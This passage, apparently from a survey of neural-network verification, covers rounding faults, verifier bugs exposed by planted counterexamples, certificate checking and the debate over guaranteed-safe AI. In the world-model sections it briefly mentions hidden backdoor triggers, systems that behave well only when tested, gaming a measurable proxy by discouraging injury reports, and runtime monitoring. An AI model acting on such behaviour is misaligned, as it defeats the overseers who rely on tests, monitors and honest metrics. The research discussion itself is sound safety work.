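The last row is the least worrying in practice, because none of the eight environments triggered the wrong answers. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, since it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce units like these. The danger is greatest for users who rely on a proof to show that a network from someone they don't trust is safe.

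A proof by bound propagation covers the running network if the machine always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues describe this condition but don't offer a tool that meets it. Rounding is also not a problem if the sums are exact in any order, as in many of the written networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked, or if the margins exceed any possible rounding error, as Mohsenvand required for Sketchpad.

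### Faults in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a programming mistake can lead to a false proof. The annual competition usually detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that every rule in a set about vision transformers held, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The organisers later found these results unsound.

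Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test networks with counterexamples that they knew about but that the usual searches miss. They worked as follows:

1. Take a random input, and choose a second input close to the edge of the permitted region around it.
2. Train the network to misclassify the second input, but only by a narrow margin.
3. At the same time, search the rest of the region for errors and train the network to correct them.
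4. Keep the planted counterexample only if much stronger searches also fail to find it.

Researchers planted 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two they examined more closely, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer. They also included questions without planted counterexamples, so developers could not assume every rule was false.

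Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. When splitting on units, both tools declared the rule proved for all ten hidden counterexamples in two of these networks. The error came from a library that both tools use, which assumed that each window starts where the last one ends, but the windows in the test networks overlapped. Because both tools made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. The library's developers have since fixed it.

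The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in three other networks, two of them small vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither can handle vision transformers. None of the tools gave a false proof for the more ordinary ReLU networks.

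Combining sound tools incorrectly can also produce false proofs. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) examines a chain of classifiers that returns the first answer that comes with a proof of robustness. The first classifier might have no proof for a photograph, while the second answers "cat" with a proof. For a slightly different photograph, the first may have a proof for "dog", so the chain's answer changes even though every proof is correct. In the worst case tested, an attack found such a change for 88.87% of the inputs that the chain had classified correctly and marked as robust.

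### A separate checker and a shared definition

Certificates can expose such faults. If a verifier made a wrong assumption about pooling, a separate checker would reject its certificate, unless the checker contained the same mistake. Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and Zhou and colleagues point out that those that do can check only their own proofs, so they can't test other developers' tools.

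A certificate can also cover the wrong network. Developers typically define and train a network in PyTorch, then export it to another file format for the verifier. Each conversion can change details, such as how the program fills in the edges of an image (padding) or which words a language model may use at each step (masking). *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate for a network with the wrong padding certifies a different calculation.

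TorchLean uses the same definition of a network for running it and for proving things about it. A developer writes the network in Lean, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations. It can evaluate this graph with exact numbers for proofs, with a detailed model of 32-bit numbers for running the network, or with intervals for computing bounds. An outside solver may supply bounds, but Lean recalculates each step before accepting them.

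The proof does not cover graphics processors. TorchLean can use them for speed, but the results then rest on the assumption that their programs compute what the definition requires. The detailed model of 32-bit numbers avoids this assumption but is much slower. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

The results so far are for small networks. A simple classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits got 349 of 360 test images right, and the Lean checker confirmed that 318 of its answers were robust to small changes. On 30 questions in the style of the verification competition, the checker confirmed 6 proofs, while an outside solver without a checker reported 13. Even those 6 checks used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so they depend on the unproved assumption that this arithmetic is correct.

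### Errors in the rule and gaps in the domain

None of this helps if the rule is wrong. The check of the weekday network exposed the wrong constant because the checker's own calendar was right. If the calendar had contained the same mistake, all 292,194 dates would have passed.

A rule can also become outdated. A network proven to match the 2024 tax schedule exactly will give wrong answers for later years that have a different schedule, even though the proof is still valid.

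Some faulty rules are true of every network because their condition never applies. The glider rule about moving fast may be one of these, since none of the listed speeds meets its printed condition. If so, a verifier would prove the rule even for a network with random weights. Developers can catch such mistakes by first using the solver to look for an input that meets the condition.

Inputs outside the domain, such as the impossible dates mentioned earlier, need a separate safeguard. A program can easily reject an impossible date before it reaches the network. It is much harder to reject everything that isn't, say, a photograph of a road sign, because that requires recognising road signs, which is what developers need the network to do.

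### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

Local robustness can forbid reasonable answers. Some handwritten digits look like two different digits, and a small change can shift which one they resemble more. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) shows a 0 that already resembles a 6. After α,β-CROWN altered it slightly, the network classified it as a 6. The altered image is a counterexample to the rule, but a person could also read it as a 6. Afzal calls such cases false positives.

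Afzal inspected the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for one digit-classification network when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. Of the 695 counterexamples, 79 (11.4%) were false positives. (The thesis gives 12.86%, but this doesn't match its counts.) For a network that classifies small photographs, 35 of 615 (5.7%) were false positives.

Afzal then relaxed the rule to allow any answer that at least three of nine other networks had given for the original image. Under the new rule, only 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were false positives, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Most of the images that failed the original rule therefore had real errors close by.

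### Asking for a probability instead

For many tasks, nobody can write down the rule that people want. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks exactly when they have only examples and no logical specification. The proofs for arithmetic and calendars show that this is not always true, but it is true for photographs and most uses of language.

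Mangal and colleagues also think that training is too random to produce a network that is right on every input. They propose to ask for a probability instead:

P(the network obeys the rule at x) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random input of the kind that occurs in use and δ is a small failure rate. A network that is not robust only on very unlikely inputs could then still count as robust. Because sampling alone is impractical for rare failures, Mangal and colleagues suggest combining it with an analysis of the network, much as Ray and Thakkar later did for ordinary programs.

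Defining which inputs occur in use is difficult. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a second network that generates realistic images of digits. Some of these images are unreadable, so requiring a correct answer on all of them would make no sense. After five people judged 100 of the images, the paper set 96% as the accuracy that would match human perception.

A low probability of failure is a poor safeguard against attackers. If a network breaks a rule on one input in a million, a service that receives a million ordinary requests a day will have about one failure a day, but an attacker who finds one such input can send it as often as they like. Local robustness was designed for this situation, and its false positives may be acceptable there.

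### Formal guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous. The rules discussed so far link a network's inputs to its outputs, but people mostly care about what happens as a result. Whether a steering command is safe, for instance, depends on the road and the other drivers. Their proposal therefore has three parts:

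- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Some researchers argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence that an AI system is safe. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can also hide a trigger in a network that is practically impossible to find, and an advanced system might recognise a test and behave well only then.

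Under the proposal, the verifier can check each output, such as a program the AI has written or a plan it proposes, so nobody has to understand the network. The AI can also supply the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker, so people would have to trust only those lines, the world model and the specification.

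The world model doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the guarantee takes its errors into account. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but 37% if it is one in a thousand.

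### The critics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

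The threats that matter most involve people and biology, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The model would also need accurate data about the body's initial state, and a map of about one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

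Even a complete proof wouldn't show that a user is using the system it describes. A buyer can't easily confirm that every circuit matches the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Models with billions of parameters are far too large for current verifiers, and proofs that treat their numbers as exact would be irrelevant anyway. With a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying each threat directly, but still wants formal methods as one approach among several.

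Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge many of the difficulties with specifications. "Harm" has no sharp boundary, and a measurable substitute may stop working once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a system that must keep reported injuries low could succeed by discouraging people from reporting them.

### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the criticism targets stronger claims than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. In the DNA example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is narrower than proving that any new virus is harmless, and it doesn't require simulating a human body. But such a rule wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has identified.

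The central disagreement is about whether anyone can build a good enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. They add that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The first argument doesn't show that people could check such a model, because a dangerous AI might have one that nobody understands.

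One proposal is for the world model to list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier would then prove that the system is safe in every case. As in bound propagation, a range that is too wide is correct but useless. If other drivers may do anything their cars can physically do, nobody can prove that a car on a busy motorway will avoid a crash. If the model excludes some of that behaviour, the proof depends on drivers never doing it.

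A reader made this objection in 2025 to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal. The defence deals with AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and the reader asked how anyone could put reliable limits on human psychology in a model. Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model's assumptions. A monitor can detect when an assumption fails and switch to a backup, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. Another comment on the defence approves of monitoring but goes too far in calling it pointless if there really were a guarantee.

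*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) develops a less demanding version of the proposal. It replaces the single world model with many theories that could explain the data, and looks for a cautious upper limit on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory. For example, if an action has a 0.1% probability of causing harm under one plausible theory and 5% under another, a cautious limit would be 5%. This allows for uncertainty about the world, but somebody still has to define harm, and the true theory has to be among those considered.

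### Developments in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research priority, but notes that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build. It also suggests converting part of what a network has learned into verified code, and compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their mother. Such code would be easier to check, but it would leave out the skills people most need neural networks for.

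*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a world model and a simplified version of it at the same time. A verifier would work on the simplified version, and the agent would measure how much that version differs from the full model. Earlier experiments showed that parts of this are possible, but the paper mainly sets out a research programme. Measuring the difference between the two models doesn't show how well either matches the real world.

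*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, supports the critics on one point, that a system whose world model predicts accurately can still cause harm through mistakes in its observations, planning or actions. This is a problem for plans that treat accuracy as sufficient, but less so for Dalrymple and colleagues' plan, which also requires a specification and a proof.

There is also a mathematical limit on systems that decide which AI agents may run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem that no finite set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't prevent developers from designing useful systems that a strict rulebook can approve, just as the general difficulty of verification didn't prevent Bhattacharjee and colleagues from proving specific networks exact.

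The two sides agree most about ordinary software. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support using formal verification to find or prevent bugs, and Dalrymple and colleagues include verified replacements for insecure software in their examples. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Until recently, few engineers could use the tools and the work was extremely slow, but AI coding agents could make it practical on a large scale. A verified access system could stop an AI agent from reaching files it has no permission to open, without anyone having to model human behaviour, but it would not determine whether the agent uses its permitted files safely.
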